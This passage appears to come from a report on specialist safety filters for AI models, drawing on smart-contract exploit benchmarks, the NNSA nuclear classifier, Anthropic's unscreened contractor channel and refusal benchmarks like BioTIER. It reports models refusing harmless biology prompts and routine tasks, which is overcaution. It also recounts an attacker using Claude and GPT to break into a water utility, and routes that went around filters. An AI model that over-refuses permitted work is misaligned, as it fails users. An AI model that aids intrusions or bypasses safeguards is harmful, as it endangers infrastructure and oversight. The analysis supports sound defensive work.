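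OpenAI scores the draining task by running the attack. It can't do this for the finding task, where the agent writes a report and a model compares it with the list of flaws that human auditors found. If the agent reports something that isn't on the list, OpenAI can't reliably tell whether it is a real flaw that the auditors missed or an invented one. Running the attack can therefore show a filter builder that a finished exploit works, but not whether a written hint about a weakness would have helped a thief.

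The repair test in *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, comes closest to testing a filter. The researchers collected 541 real thefts and asked agents to repair 94 of the contracts involved. They then replayed the original attack, which had to fail, and ordinary users' past transactions, which had to succeed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped the attack in 93 of the 94 cases but left all the ordinary transactions working in only one. GPT-5.5 stopped fewer than half of the attacks, but 22 of its repairs passed both checks, so ranking the models by blocked attacks alone would have put the worse one first.

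### What auditors add

Subject specialists can spot wrong labels in a benchmark. OpenZeppelin reviewed part of EVMbench two weeks after its release and concluded that at least four flaws labelled high severity were not exploitable. In two of them, arithmetic checks built into the programming language would have stopped the attack. A third relied on reusing a signature on a different network, but the contract tied each signature to one network. The fourth relied on cancelling an order twice to get a double refund, which the contract already prevented.

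OpenZeppelin found four errors in a benchmark of 120 flaws, but it looked only at audits from after August 2025. By Peng, Wu and Zhou's count, about 36 of the 40 sets of contracts are older than that, so the part OpenZeppelin reviewed must have been small and its error rate much higher than four in 120. The rest of the benchmark may be better, because all four errors concern Tempo, a blockchain for payments, and OpenAI took those cases from Tempo's own security process instead of from the public competitions.

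OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing AI tools, so it benefits from showing that benchmarks need experts. That is only a weak reason to doubt the four arguments, because they are about specific lines of public code that any competent programmer can check. OpenAI's page now lists 117 flaws instead of 120, without an explanation, so it is unclear whether the change was a response to the criticism.

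EVMbench still contained errors after Paradigm supplied specialist knowledge for checking the tasks, which is awkward for anyone selling expertise. A second group of specialists, who had a reason to look for mistakes, found them. Much of that work could be automated. If every label had to come with an attack that runs, as OpenZeppelin recommends, most errors of this sort would show up without an expert reading the code.

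It is also unclear how long auditors will know more than the models. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* (2026) compares AI agents with the human auditors at Dedaub, another audit firm, on eight old audits. On the six written in Solidity, the most common language for smart contracts, the typical agent found 45% of the 22 serious flaws that the auditors had reported, up from 23% in June, about four months earlier. A leading model with a single short prompt also found 45%, and the best purpose-built system found 60%, or about three more flaws.

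The agents were weakest on flaws in a contract's business rules and accounting, because finding these requires knowing what the program is meant to do. But they found 16 serious flaws that the auditors had missed, though none was critical. Dedaub ran each agent only once, but because it sells audits itself, it is unlikely to exaggerate how fast AI is catching up. A supplier of general knowledge about contract flaws would be selling something that AI developers are rapidly getting from their own models. Knowledge of one particular contract and its intended behaviour will probably keep its value for longer, but it is more useful in an audit than in a filter for a chatbot with millions of users.

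### Wallets that screen transactions

Outside companies already sell filters for cryptocurrency, though these screen transactions instead of conversations. The customers are companies that make wallets, the programs people use to store the keys to their money and sign payments. MetaMask, one of the best-known wallets, began offering optional alerts from the security company Blockaid in October 2023, and its owner, Consensys, later turned them on by default. Blockaid also lists the wallet of Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, as a customer.

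Privy, which supplies wallets to other businesses, says that when a user is about to sign a transaction, Blockaid simulates it to work out which tokens would leave the wallet and which would arrive. Blockaid then rates the transaction as safe, suspicious or malicious, and the wallet shows the rating before the user signs. MetaMask says it also warns users about fraudulent applications, using a list that Blockaid updates by scanning for new ones.

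The arrangement resembles the hosted screening service that an AI developer might buy, and wallets have dealt with some of the same problems, including privacy and speed. Most wallets that offer such alerts send their users' transactions to another company. According to Consensys, MetaMask and Blockaid instead built a module that simulates transactions without sharing that data. Blockaid says it returns a verdict in under 300 milliseconds, a delay that a person about to sign a payment would barely notice.

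Blockaid advertises a false-positive rate below 0.002%, or fewer than 20 wrong flags in every million harmless transactions. If that figure is right and 100 transactions in a million are malicious, more than two-thirds of the filter's flags would be correct even if it caught only half of the malicious transactions. At the same base rate, fewer than one in eleven flags from the conversation filter in the earlier example were correct. Blockaid's *Wallet Security* also claims a detection rate of 97% for malicious applications, compared with 10% for two leading competitors. Blockaid ran the comparison itself on 1,000 malicious connections. If the sample came from threats it already tracked, the test would heavily favour its own filter, so a buyer should want the test repeated on someone else's sample.

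Even if all these figures hold, they would not carry over to conversations. A transaction is a complete instruction, so the software can calculate its effect before it happens, whereas the effect of a chatbot's answer depends on what the reader does next. Wallet users also want to be stopped when someone has tricked them into approving a fraudulent payment, and they can overrule the filter if it makes a mistake. An AI developer can't let everyone overrule its filter, because the person asking may intend harm.

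For the same reason, wallet screening does little against the thefts in SCONE-bench. It protects people from signing away their own money, but a thief who attacks a contract signs the transaction willingly and has no reason to use a wallet that screens transactions.

The two kinds of screening overlap when an AI agent has its own wallet. MetaMask offers agents a transaction tool with Blockaid's scanning built in. The tool automatically rejects malicious transactions and holds flagged ones until the user approves them. Here an outside specialist's filter screens an AI system's actions, which is close to the arrangement that AI developers have not publicly adopted for biology or cybersecurity. But the wallet company chose and installed the filter without the AI developer's involvement. The filter works because the agent's last step is a transaction, so it would not catch an agent that only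 explained how to rob a contract.

### Industrial control and the Monterrey intrusion

Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical equipment, such as the pumps in a waterworks or the switches in a power grid. Engineers call them operational technology, to distinguish them from office information technology. An attack on a control system could cut off a city's water, whereas an attack on an office network may expose data or stop people working.

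The people who understand industrial control systems mostly work for the plants that use them, the manufacturers that build them and a few specialised security companies. Dragos, one of those companies, has investigated attacks and searched for vulnerabilities in industrial systems for more than a decade. It points out that most AI tools for finding vulnerabilities were developed around office systems, and that industrial software stays in service for much longer, so its flaws carry a different kind of risk. Dragos has joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. It uses the model to look for flaws in its own products and shares what it learns, but its announcement doesn't mention building a filter.

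Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, published in May 2026, gives the most detailed public account of an attacker using AI models against an industrial target. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown person or group broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's material and asked Dragos to examine the part concerning one victim, the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that the models had written.

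Dragos investigators recognised that one server on the utility's office network was a gateway to the systems that monitor and control its equipment. Someone who knew only office networks might have taken it for another login page. The investigators also saw that Claude had identified the server's importance on its own, although the attacker had shown no previous interest in industrial systems and little knowledge of them. The attacker then used Claude to try to get into the control interface and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems by any other route.

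Dragos also judged that the attack's techniques were already public and that the models contributed no new way of attacking industrial equipment, though they made the work much faster. Claude picked out the gateway within hours, which would normally have taken a person considerably longer. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and recommends it in the same article, so it had a commercial reason to exaggerate the threat, but its account is restrained. Its judgement applies to models available up to February, and Mythos Preview's results on smart contracts in May suggest that it could soon be out of date.

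The case supports a specialist filter less than it first appears to. The link between an obscure piece of software and a water system is the kind of information one would hope to buy from an industrial specialist, but Claude already had it. The developer needed a way to act on that information. The attacker had also already spent weeks using Claude to break into ordinary office networks, and a general cybersecurity filter should have caught that before any industrial equipment was involved.

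A specialist could still help with the requests in between by writing down which questions belong to maintenance and which make sense only for an intruder. Plant engineers routinely look up the manual for a control product or ask how its login works, so a filter triggered by product names would repeat the mistake of the biology guards that refused anything mentioning Ebola. But expertise alone won't make up for missing context. Dragos reached its conclusions by reading hundreds of files together after the event, knowing that they came from a break-in, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time has a much harder job.

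OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine, for its article *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems. It called such analysis "inherently dual use", because security teams do the same when they respond to an attack. It also said it had banned the accounts. The "dual use" description is fair, because a stolen file can look the same to the model as a file supplied by the company that owns it. The magazine also asked Anthropic for comment, but the article includes no reply.

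Anthropic's own classifiers now cover some industrial control requests. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 sort cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The prohibited group includes sabotage of physical systems by computer. The high-risk group, which Fable 5 also blocks, includes some assessments of industrial control systems. An outside supplier would therefore have to show that it could sort these requests better than Anthropic does.

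### How the two domains compare with biology

Smart contracts, industrial control and biology differ in ways that affect what an outside filter could do.

| | Biology | Smart contracts | Industrial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one verify harm? | Mostly by prediction | Yes, by running the attack on a copy | Only on test equipment or after an incident |
| Can one share examples? | Often too dangerous | Yes, and many are public | Partly |
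| Does identity matter more than content? | For dual-use requests | Almost always, but it is hard to check | Usually, and it is easier to check |
| Do suppliers exist? | Prototypes and one struggling company | For audits and transactions | For protecting plants |

Smart contracts are the best of the three fields for producing reliable labels because harm can be verified. In biology, Quan and colleagues had to rely on software that predicts whether a protein is toxic. In industrial control, nobody can responsibly test an attack on a city's water equipment, and a result from a laboratory copy may not hold for a plant with different machines. But a reliable label shows only that an exploit works. An auditor's proof of concept also works, so a filter trained on perfectly labelled data would still be unable to distinguish an auditor from a thief.

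Sharing is easy for smart contracts because the thefts are public. *Beyond Copying* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a public record of 2,277 incidents across the blockchain industry, with losses of about $38.6 billion. Xiao and colleagues decided to publish SCONE-bench because they reasoned that thieves already have a strong financial incentive to build such tools, so defenders gain more from the release. It would be reckless to publish a list of dangerous biological sequences on the same reasoning.

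A model can pass a test built from public examples by remembering or looking up the answer. *Beyond Copying* describes a system that rebuilds a contract from a real case and changes the conditions for reaching the flaw, so that the published attack fails but an adapted one succeeds. The system also builds a repaired version on which the adapted attack must fail. Across six models with access to the published answers, the success rate was on average 10.9 percentage points lower on the changed contracts than on the unchanged ones. Someone testing a filter could use the same method to produce new cases that no supplier has trained on. The pairs of vulnerable and repaired contracts would be less useful, because a request to attack either one looks equally suspicious.

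Industrial control falls between the other two. The techniques in the Monterrey case were public, so examples of them would reveal little. The layout of a particular plant would reveal more, and because industrial equipment stays in use for so long, a published weakness could remain dangerous for years. A specialist with a confidential collection of real incidents, as Dragos must have, holds information that an AI developer can't easily gather for itself. That collection is a better reason to involve an outside company than the company's general knowledge of control systems.

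Identity checks in both domains need to establish whether the person has permission to test the contract or plant in question. A developer can check who a utility is, because it has an address and a regulator. Anthropic recommends the Defense tier of its vetting programme for most operators of critical infrastructure, but running such infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for the Specialized tier. The programme prohibits physical damage in every tier, so the content of a request still matters even when the user is known.

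Smart contracts are harder in this respect. Developers are often anonymous, and Xiao and colleagues could find no way to contact the owner of one of the two flawed contracts. A well-known audit firm can prove its identity, but an independent auditor in a public competition may have only a username. An audit firm could help by confirming that a contract's owner has authorised a test, which would distinguish auditors from thieves better than any reading of the request.

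Both domains have more established suppliers than biology does. OpenZeppelin and Dedaub sell smart contract audits, Blockaid sells transaction screening, and Dragos sells protection for industrial networks. Their customers are the people who stand to lose money or equipment. A filter for AI conversations would be a different product and would need a different buyer. No specialist filter for conversations about smart contracts or industrial control appears to be public, although one could easily exist under a private contract or as a small, little-noticed project.

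## Building a filter with a developer and putting it into service

Anthropic's nuclear-weapons classifier is the best-documented case of an AI developer and an outside body building a filter together. Anthropic made it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons, and announced it in August 2025. The project is unusual because the NNSA holds secrets that no company could acquire by hiring. But a private supplier would go through most of the same steps and have the same difficulty over who may see which information.

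### From expert testing to a classifier

From April 2024, NNSA staff spent about a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment (deliberately trying to draw out dangerous answers). Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported during the testing that Anthropic had not disclosed the findings but planned to share them with scientific laboratories. The secrecy is understandable, but it prevents the public from judging how thorough the groundwork was. If the models of the time knew little about weapons, the testers would have had few dangerous answers to learn from.

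The NNSA then drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation concerns weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote this hazard definition at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Any specialist with secrets has to settle early what the developer's engineers may read, because they can't use a definition they aren't allowed to see. This presumably means leaving out some detail, since an indicator that would itself reveal a secret can't go on the list. The filter may therefore be weakest where the knowledge is most sensitive.

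Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. The NNSA could not release classified material and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. The NNSA supplied a few examples, and Anthropic used them to generate more than 300 test prompts (the figure is from FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked each classification. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the process.

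The NNSA supplied a definition, examples and expert judgement, while Anthropic wrote the software, ran it and kept the conversations. Anthropic says the hardest part was getting a security agency and a private company to work together, rather than the technical work.

In the test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. It classified 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported this overall accuracy, rounded to 96%, but it is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the share of prompts that were harmful.

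The published figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and made no other errors, and errors made up 3.8% of all verdicts, so the harmful share was 0.038/0.052. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the same classifier would have been 97.4% accurate. In real traffic with 100 harmful turns in every million, a filter that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate.

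This also means that only about 80 of the prompts were harmless, too few to show that the classifier would rarely flag ordinary users. Anthropic acknowledges that its synthetic prompts were either clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so the test left out the borderline cases that cause most of the difficulty in biology. It did not say whether the final figures came from new prompts or from the ones it had used for revisions. If it reused prompts, the score is probably too high.

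### What changed with real conversations

Anthropic next ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its monitoring. Starting with monitoring is sensible because a false alarm only takes up some of a reviewer's time, whereas if the filter blocked requests, it would turn away a user who had done nothing wrong.

False alarms soon followed when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news. People asked Claude about them, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations as dangerous. The same classifier had raised no false alarms in testing, but people were now asking about different subjects, and no test written beforehand could have included questions about that week's news.

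Anthropic says that a second step, called hierarchical summarization, corrected these errors. It reviews many flagged conversations together, which makes it easier to see that a group of them concerns current events. However, a step that removes false alarms can also remove real ones. Anthropic uses a similar step when it monitors its own staff's AI agents for misbehaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this step cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true ones. Those monitors look for something quite different from nuclear questions, so the figures don't apply here. They are still a good reason to measure the detection rate after the last step, even though a supplier might prefer to quote the rate after the first.

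Anthropic's main evidence that the classifier catches real danger is that it flagged prompts from the company's own red teamers, who were running routine tests with deliberately alarming prompts and didn't know the classifier was in use. This is better evidence than a demonstration because nobody arranged the tests for the classifier's benefit. But alarming prompts from professional testers are easier to catch than a careful person's questions, and Anthropic's announcement gave no detection rate or false-positive rate for live traffic.

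No other developer appears to have announced that it uses the classifier. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum as a blueprint, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Under the blueprint, each company would work with the NNSA, so a second developer would probably need its own agreement with the agency before it could read the list of indicators. It would then have to test the filter on its own traffic, and these two steps may well be harder than implementing the software.

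The Frontier Model Forum has a group on nuclear risks, and the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* lists shared safeguards among the group's aims. But its published research, in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), covers a related hazard, the theft of civilian nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities, for which a list of weapons indicators would be only partly suitable. Five months after Anthropic offered its blueprint, the Forum still described uncertainty about which safeguards developers should build and deploy in this field. A developer may have adopted the classifier without saying so, since companies disclose little about their filters.

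### Where the filter runs and who reads the conversations

Anthropic built and ran the filter, so the NNSA never had to decide how to deliver it. A supplier that trains its own classifier must either hand over the classifier's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or run the classifier itself as a service.

Handing over the weights suits the developer in most respects. Conversations stay in-house, and the filter keeps working if the supplier goes out of business, which is a real possibility after what happened to Lunai Bioworks. But the supplier loses control of the filter. A developer, or anyone who steals the weights from it, could study the filter for as long as they liked and learn roughly what the confidential definition contains. The supplier also might not know what threshold the developer had set, or whether the filter was switched on.

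With a hosted service, by contrast, the supplier keeps its secrets, can update the filter within minutes and can see whether requests are arriving, but it must read users' conversations. Limiting the service to the second stage of a cascade reduces the number of conversations the supplier reads, but almost all of them would still come from innocent people. In the earlier example of a million turns, the first stage passed on about 50,000, of which 98 were harmful. If the filter covered biology, many of the senders would be scientists with unpublished work, and some might work for companies that compete with the supplier's other clients.

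One compromise would be for the supplier to run its filter on locked machines inside the developer's data centre. Conversations would stay in the building, and the developer could not copy the filter. But the developer would have to let software it can't inspect read its users' messages. It would want to block that software's outside connections, so the supplier could no longer update it within minutes. The inconvenience may be worthwhile for a list of dangerous sequences, where the second stage checks little traffic and secrecy matters a great deal. Handing over the weights is simpler for an ordinary text classifier.

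The nuclear project shows that a specialist can help build a filter without reading any real conversations, but a specialist who can't see the traffic can miss the filter's mistakes. Only Anthropic could see that news events were setting off the classifier, and an outside supplier in the NNSA's position would have gone on believing that the false-positive rate was zero. To help such a supplier learn about errors, the developer could write synthetic versions of the conversations that the filter got wrong, keeping the feature that caused the mistake and changing everything that might identify the user. This takes staff time, so the supplier should get the developer to agree to it in the contract.

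### Who sets the threshold

The developer usually has the better claim to set the threshold, because it knows how many users complain and decides what happens when the filter flags a conversation. A company that only sends flagged conversations to a reviewer can set a lower threshold than one that refuses to answer.

The specialist knows better how bad a miss would be than an engineer, who can't tell from the filter's scores. Suppose that a million turns include 100 harmful ones, and that a filter at its present threshold catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1,000 harmless turns. A lower threshold would catch 98 but wrongly flag 10,000, which is 3,000 more harmless turns flagged for each additional harmful one caught. That might be absurd if the harmful turn were a request for a well-known poison, and reasonable if it were a request for a missing step towards a pandemic virus.

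The supplier and developer could agree to share the choice of threshold. The supplier would set a minimum detection rate for the most serious part of the hazard definition, measured on confidential test cases, and the developer could choose any threshold that met it. Less serious parts would have lower minimums or none. The developer would record every threshold change and tell the supplier, which would otherwise be blamed for misses caused by a threshold it had never approved.

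### Updates and breakdowns

A filter needs updates when the science changes, when the developer releases a new model that phrases its answers differently, or when the old definition turns out to be wrong. To narrow Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic first revised the written definition to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then wrote new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still caught harmful content. An outside supplier could do most of this, but the developer would have to install the updated filter.

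A cautious developer installs an update in stages. The new version first scores traffic while the old version continues to make the decisions. If the scores look right, the new version takes over a small share of the traffic, then the rest, and the developer keeps the old version ready in case of trouble. Sending an update to every customer at once is quicker, but a small mistake can then affect all of them, as happened in July 2024 when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers.

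Staging is far better at revealing a rise in false positives than a drop in detection. Suppose the new version scores 100,000 turns, of which about 10 are harmful. If its false-positive rate has risen from 0.1% to 1%, it will flag about 1,000 harmless turns instead of 100, and the developer will notice almost at once. If its detection rate has fallen from 95% to 80%, it will catch about 8 harmful turns instead of 9 or 10, which the developer won't notice. The developer therefore needs to run a fixed set of harmful test cases on each new version before it replaces the old one.

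When a new danger becomes public, a supplier has to balance speed against caution in updating the filter. A new entry on a list of sequences is easy to check and remove, so the supplier could reasonably send it out within hours. But a retrained classifier should go through every stage, because retraining can change its verdicts on subjects that nobody meant to affect.

Both parties must also decide in advance what happens when the filter breaks. It can fail open, which lets traffic through unscreened, or fail closed, which stops traffic. A hosted service that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. If the service screened everything, failing closed would shut down the whole chatbot for those hours, which few developers would accept from a supplier. Failing open would leave the most dangerous subjects unprotected during an outage, which an attacker might cause deliberately.

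A cascade makes this choice easier. If only the second stage breaks, the developer can fail closed for the turns that the first stage has flagged, about 5% in the earlier example, and carry on as normal with the rest. It could also send the flagged turns to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with some flagged questions to Fable 5, so that a student with homework still gets an answer. Failing open is defensible for less serious hazards if the system that stores conversations is still working and the developer checks the unscreened ones once the filter is back.

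### Eleven months without the biology filter

Anthropic's blocking and record-keeping failed together in 2025 and 2026. The company introduced classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they screened none of the traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers to help with training. Anthropic disclosed this in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, and Constantin (2026) drew attention to it in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

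About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with a model. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of those vendors could not have screened out the kind of person the filters are meant to stop.

The cause was a single setting, intended only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging. As a result, no reviewer saw the flagged traffic, and the only way to find it later was to go back to the raw transcripts.

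Anthropic later used a model, Claude Sonnet 5, to read everything people had typed on the platforms during the period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no misuse that had given anyone practical help, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the disclosure.

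Serious misuse by contractors was probably rare or absent, but the review can't rule it out. A model that reads so much text will miss some cases, and neither account of the review gives its miss rate. The model also read only what people asked, not what Claude answered.

The episode could have happened even with perfectly accurate classifiers. If a share *c* of all harmful traffic passes through a filter with detection rate *d*, the developer catches only *cd* of the total. With a detection rate of 95% and coverage of 80%, it catches 76%. Raising the detection rate to 99% would bring the total to 79%, while extending coverage to all harmful traffic would bring it to 95%.

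This calculation should use the share of harmful traffic that the filter covers, which can be much lower than its share of all traffic. Contractors may account for a small part of Claude's traffic, but someone who means harm and knows of an unscreened route will use it. Mowshowitz similarly says that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had gone around them rather than through them. In another example from Anthropic's report, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Mythos Preview. In that case the company had logs, reviewed them and judged the risk to be low.

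*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends several remedies that would also suit an outside supplier. The switch that turns off blocking should never affect the logs. A separate system should count the requests that enter and those the filter has checked, and raise an alarm if the totals differ. The operator should also regularly send the filter a test message that it ought to flag, because a filter that has stopped running looks like one that has found nothing. An hourly test message would have exposed the contractor gap on the first day.

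That is true only if someone had sent the message through the contractor platforms. Anthropic had left those platforms out of its February risk assessment, so a test of every route in that assessment would have passed. The first requirement is therefore a complete list of the ways anyone can reach the model, including staff, contractors, testers and business customers. A supplier can't draw up that list itself, but it can ask for one and state in the contract which routes its published detection rate applies to.

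### Who should control the filter

The contractor gap is an argument for having an independent body, rather than the developer, decide how the filter is set and when it may be off. Anthropic ran the filter, decided which systems to examine, and judged the risk to be very low in February while the gap was still open, a rating it has since corrected to low. A developer also loses customers when a filter is too strict, so it has a motive to loosen the filter, which an independent body would not have.

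The outside checks on Anthropic were limited. Mowshowitz points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a say in how the company is run, may request an external review of the risk report but has not done so. The evaluation organisation METR did review another part of the report, on misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that the company could veto or redact their review, though they expect different terms for future work. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a reviewer who works from a company's own report is unlikely to find a system that the company forgot to examine.

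Independent control alone would not have prevented the gap. An outside body with full authority over the biology classifier would have approved its definition and threshold, but the classifier still would not have run on the contractor platforms. The fault was in how Anthropic had connected its systems, and only people with access to those systems could have discovered it.

Giving an independent body control of the filter also has drawbacks. When news events set off false alarms in the nuclear classifier, a developer that needed an outsider's permission to adjust it might have had to leave them in place for days. The body would need engineers who understand each developer's systems, and it would hold secrets that attackers want. It would also have a good deal of power over what people may ask. If it loses nothing when a filter blocks vaccine research, it may set the filter too strictly, just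 as a developer may set it too loosely.

In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test their models for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons and offensive cyber operations, show how they have reduced those risks, and answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results. The agency would judge the outcome, and the developer would still run the filter. This seems better than giving outsiders control of the filter, provided that the agency doesn't have to rely on tests the developer has chosen.

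Mowshowitz concludes from the risk report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is much better at finding weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards than the company's other methods are. A specialist supplier or an auditor could play a similar role in daily operation, with the right to see the inventory of routes, send test messages through any of them without warning, and receive the results directly. The developer could still change a threshold in an emergency, but if it loosened the filter for the most serious hazards, the change would expire after a few days unless the outside body agreed to it.

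## Testing whether a filter is good enough

A contract can set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-positive rate, but someone has to measure the filter's actual rates. This takes a surprisingly large number of test cases because harmful conversations are so rare. The earlier examples assumed 100 harmful turns in every million. If only 10 of every million conversations are harmful, a filter with the same 95% detection rate and 0.1% false-positive rate catches 9 or 10 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

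Better detection barely changes that proportion, because a filter that caught all ten would still raise the same 1,000 false alarms. For half of its flags to be right, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one harmless conversation in 100,000. Whether a developer needs this depends on what happens after a flag. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each one, the false alarms from a million conversations take about 83 hours to review. A small service might manage that, but one handling many millions of conversations a day could not.

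### How many cases a test needs

A filter that makes no mistakes in a test may still make some in use. If its true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance that it handles *n* harmless cases without a mistake is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit for *f* at the value that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/*n*.

The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA wrongly flagged none of the roughly 80 harmless prompts in its test. With so few prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 3.7%, or 37,000 in every million harmless conversations. The test gives much better evidence about detection, because it used roughly 220 harmful prompts, enough to place the detection rate for prompts of that kind between about 91% and 97%.

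To show that a filter's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs to run it on about 3,000 harmless cases without a mistake. If the filter makes one mistake, the test needs about 4,700 cases, and if it makes two, about 6,300. The 3,000-case test is hard on suppliers. A filter with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would average three mistakes and pass only one time in 20, and a filter ten times better would still fail about a quarter of the time. A supplier should therefore ask for a longer test that allows a few mistakes.

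These calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of the prompts the filter will receive. Three thousand prompts written from one template, like those used to train and test BioSafe-Guard, provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent ones.

Real traffic solves much of this problem for false positives. A random sample of 30,000 conversations would contain 0.3 harmful ones on average, so almost every flag would be a false positive. Reviewers would need to read only the flagged conversations. If they found 30 false positives, the true rate would probably be between 0.07% and 0.14%.

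Nobody can measure detection this way, because collecting 60 harmful conversations would take a sample of about six million, and someone would have to find the ones the filter missed. Testers have to write harmful cases instead. If the filter catches all of 60 cases, that is enough to show a detection rate of at least 95%. If it misses four out of 100, the test shows a rate of at least 91%. The cases have to be written by people who know the hazard, and biology now has three substantial sets of such cases.

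### BioTIER and its moving scores

The largest set comes from SecureBio, the organisation that tested GPT-6 Astra. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts written by 15 experts with doctorates. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and entered the benchmark only if the reviewers agreed on it. The prompts fall into three tiers:

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
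|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Almost nobody |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Verified scientists |
| Related biology | 144 | Everyone |

The team ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. It then used three small models to check whether each response contained the substance of what was requested. Responses that did counted as answers even if they included warnings.

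DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the hazardous prompts (the top two tiers together), the lowest share of any model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%, the highest. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its wrong refusals were concentrated in the ten of the 24 harmless themes that were deliberately placed close to the boundary, so it refused a smaller share of ordinary biology questions than the overall figure suggests.

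The four models that refused hazardous prompts most often still answered some, and 42–45% of those came from a single theme, whose subject Marshall and colleagues keep secret. These four models answered up to 83% of the theme's prompts, and most of the 52 models answered all of them. A real gap in the models' safeguards seems the more likely explanation, because the experts placed the subject in their highest tier and had to agree on each prompt. But developers may disagree with SecureBio about how dangerous the subject is, and outsiders can't judge while it stays secret.

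The published percentages imply that this theme has only about a dozen of the 398 prompts. A filter could miss all of them and lose just three points from its overall score. A buyer should therefore require a minimum detection rate for each theme. A dozen prompts are too few to test whether a filter meets that minimum, because a filter that caught all twelve might still miss about a fifth of such requests.

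BioTIER also showed how quickly a test result can go out of date. On July 2, 2026, the team repeated the test on four models first tested only weeks before. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%. On the harmless prompts, no model's refusal rate changed by more than about two points.

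The way Gemini refused also changed. At first the model itself declined, but by July nearly all refusals were blocks at the API, the interface through which other programs send requests to the model. Google had apparently added a filter or made an existing one stricter. Detection rose by 28 points, with almost no increase in refusals of harmless questions.

SecureBio now runs the benchmark regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% between early October and early November. SecureBio traced both changes to blocks at the API, so the developers had probably adjusted their filters rather than their models. Most other models' results changed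 little. By the second week of November, a buyer relying on an October test of Opus 5.5 would have greatly overestimated its false positives.

BioTIER records whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct or would help anyone do harm. It also uses single, plain requests, so a high score is no evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker.

### Paired tasks and matched prompts

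*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on longer jobs. LatchBio, which employs several of the researchers, took the tasks for its test of free guard models from this benchmark. The benchmark has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hazard hidden in the accompanying data. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model use tools and open files.

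The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than tasks with hidden hazards. Most refusals came from API filters, before the model examined the data. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model refused another 4%.

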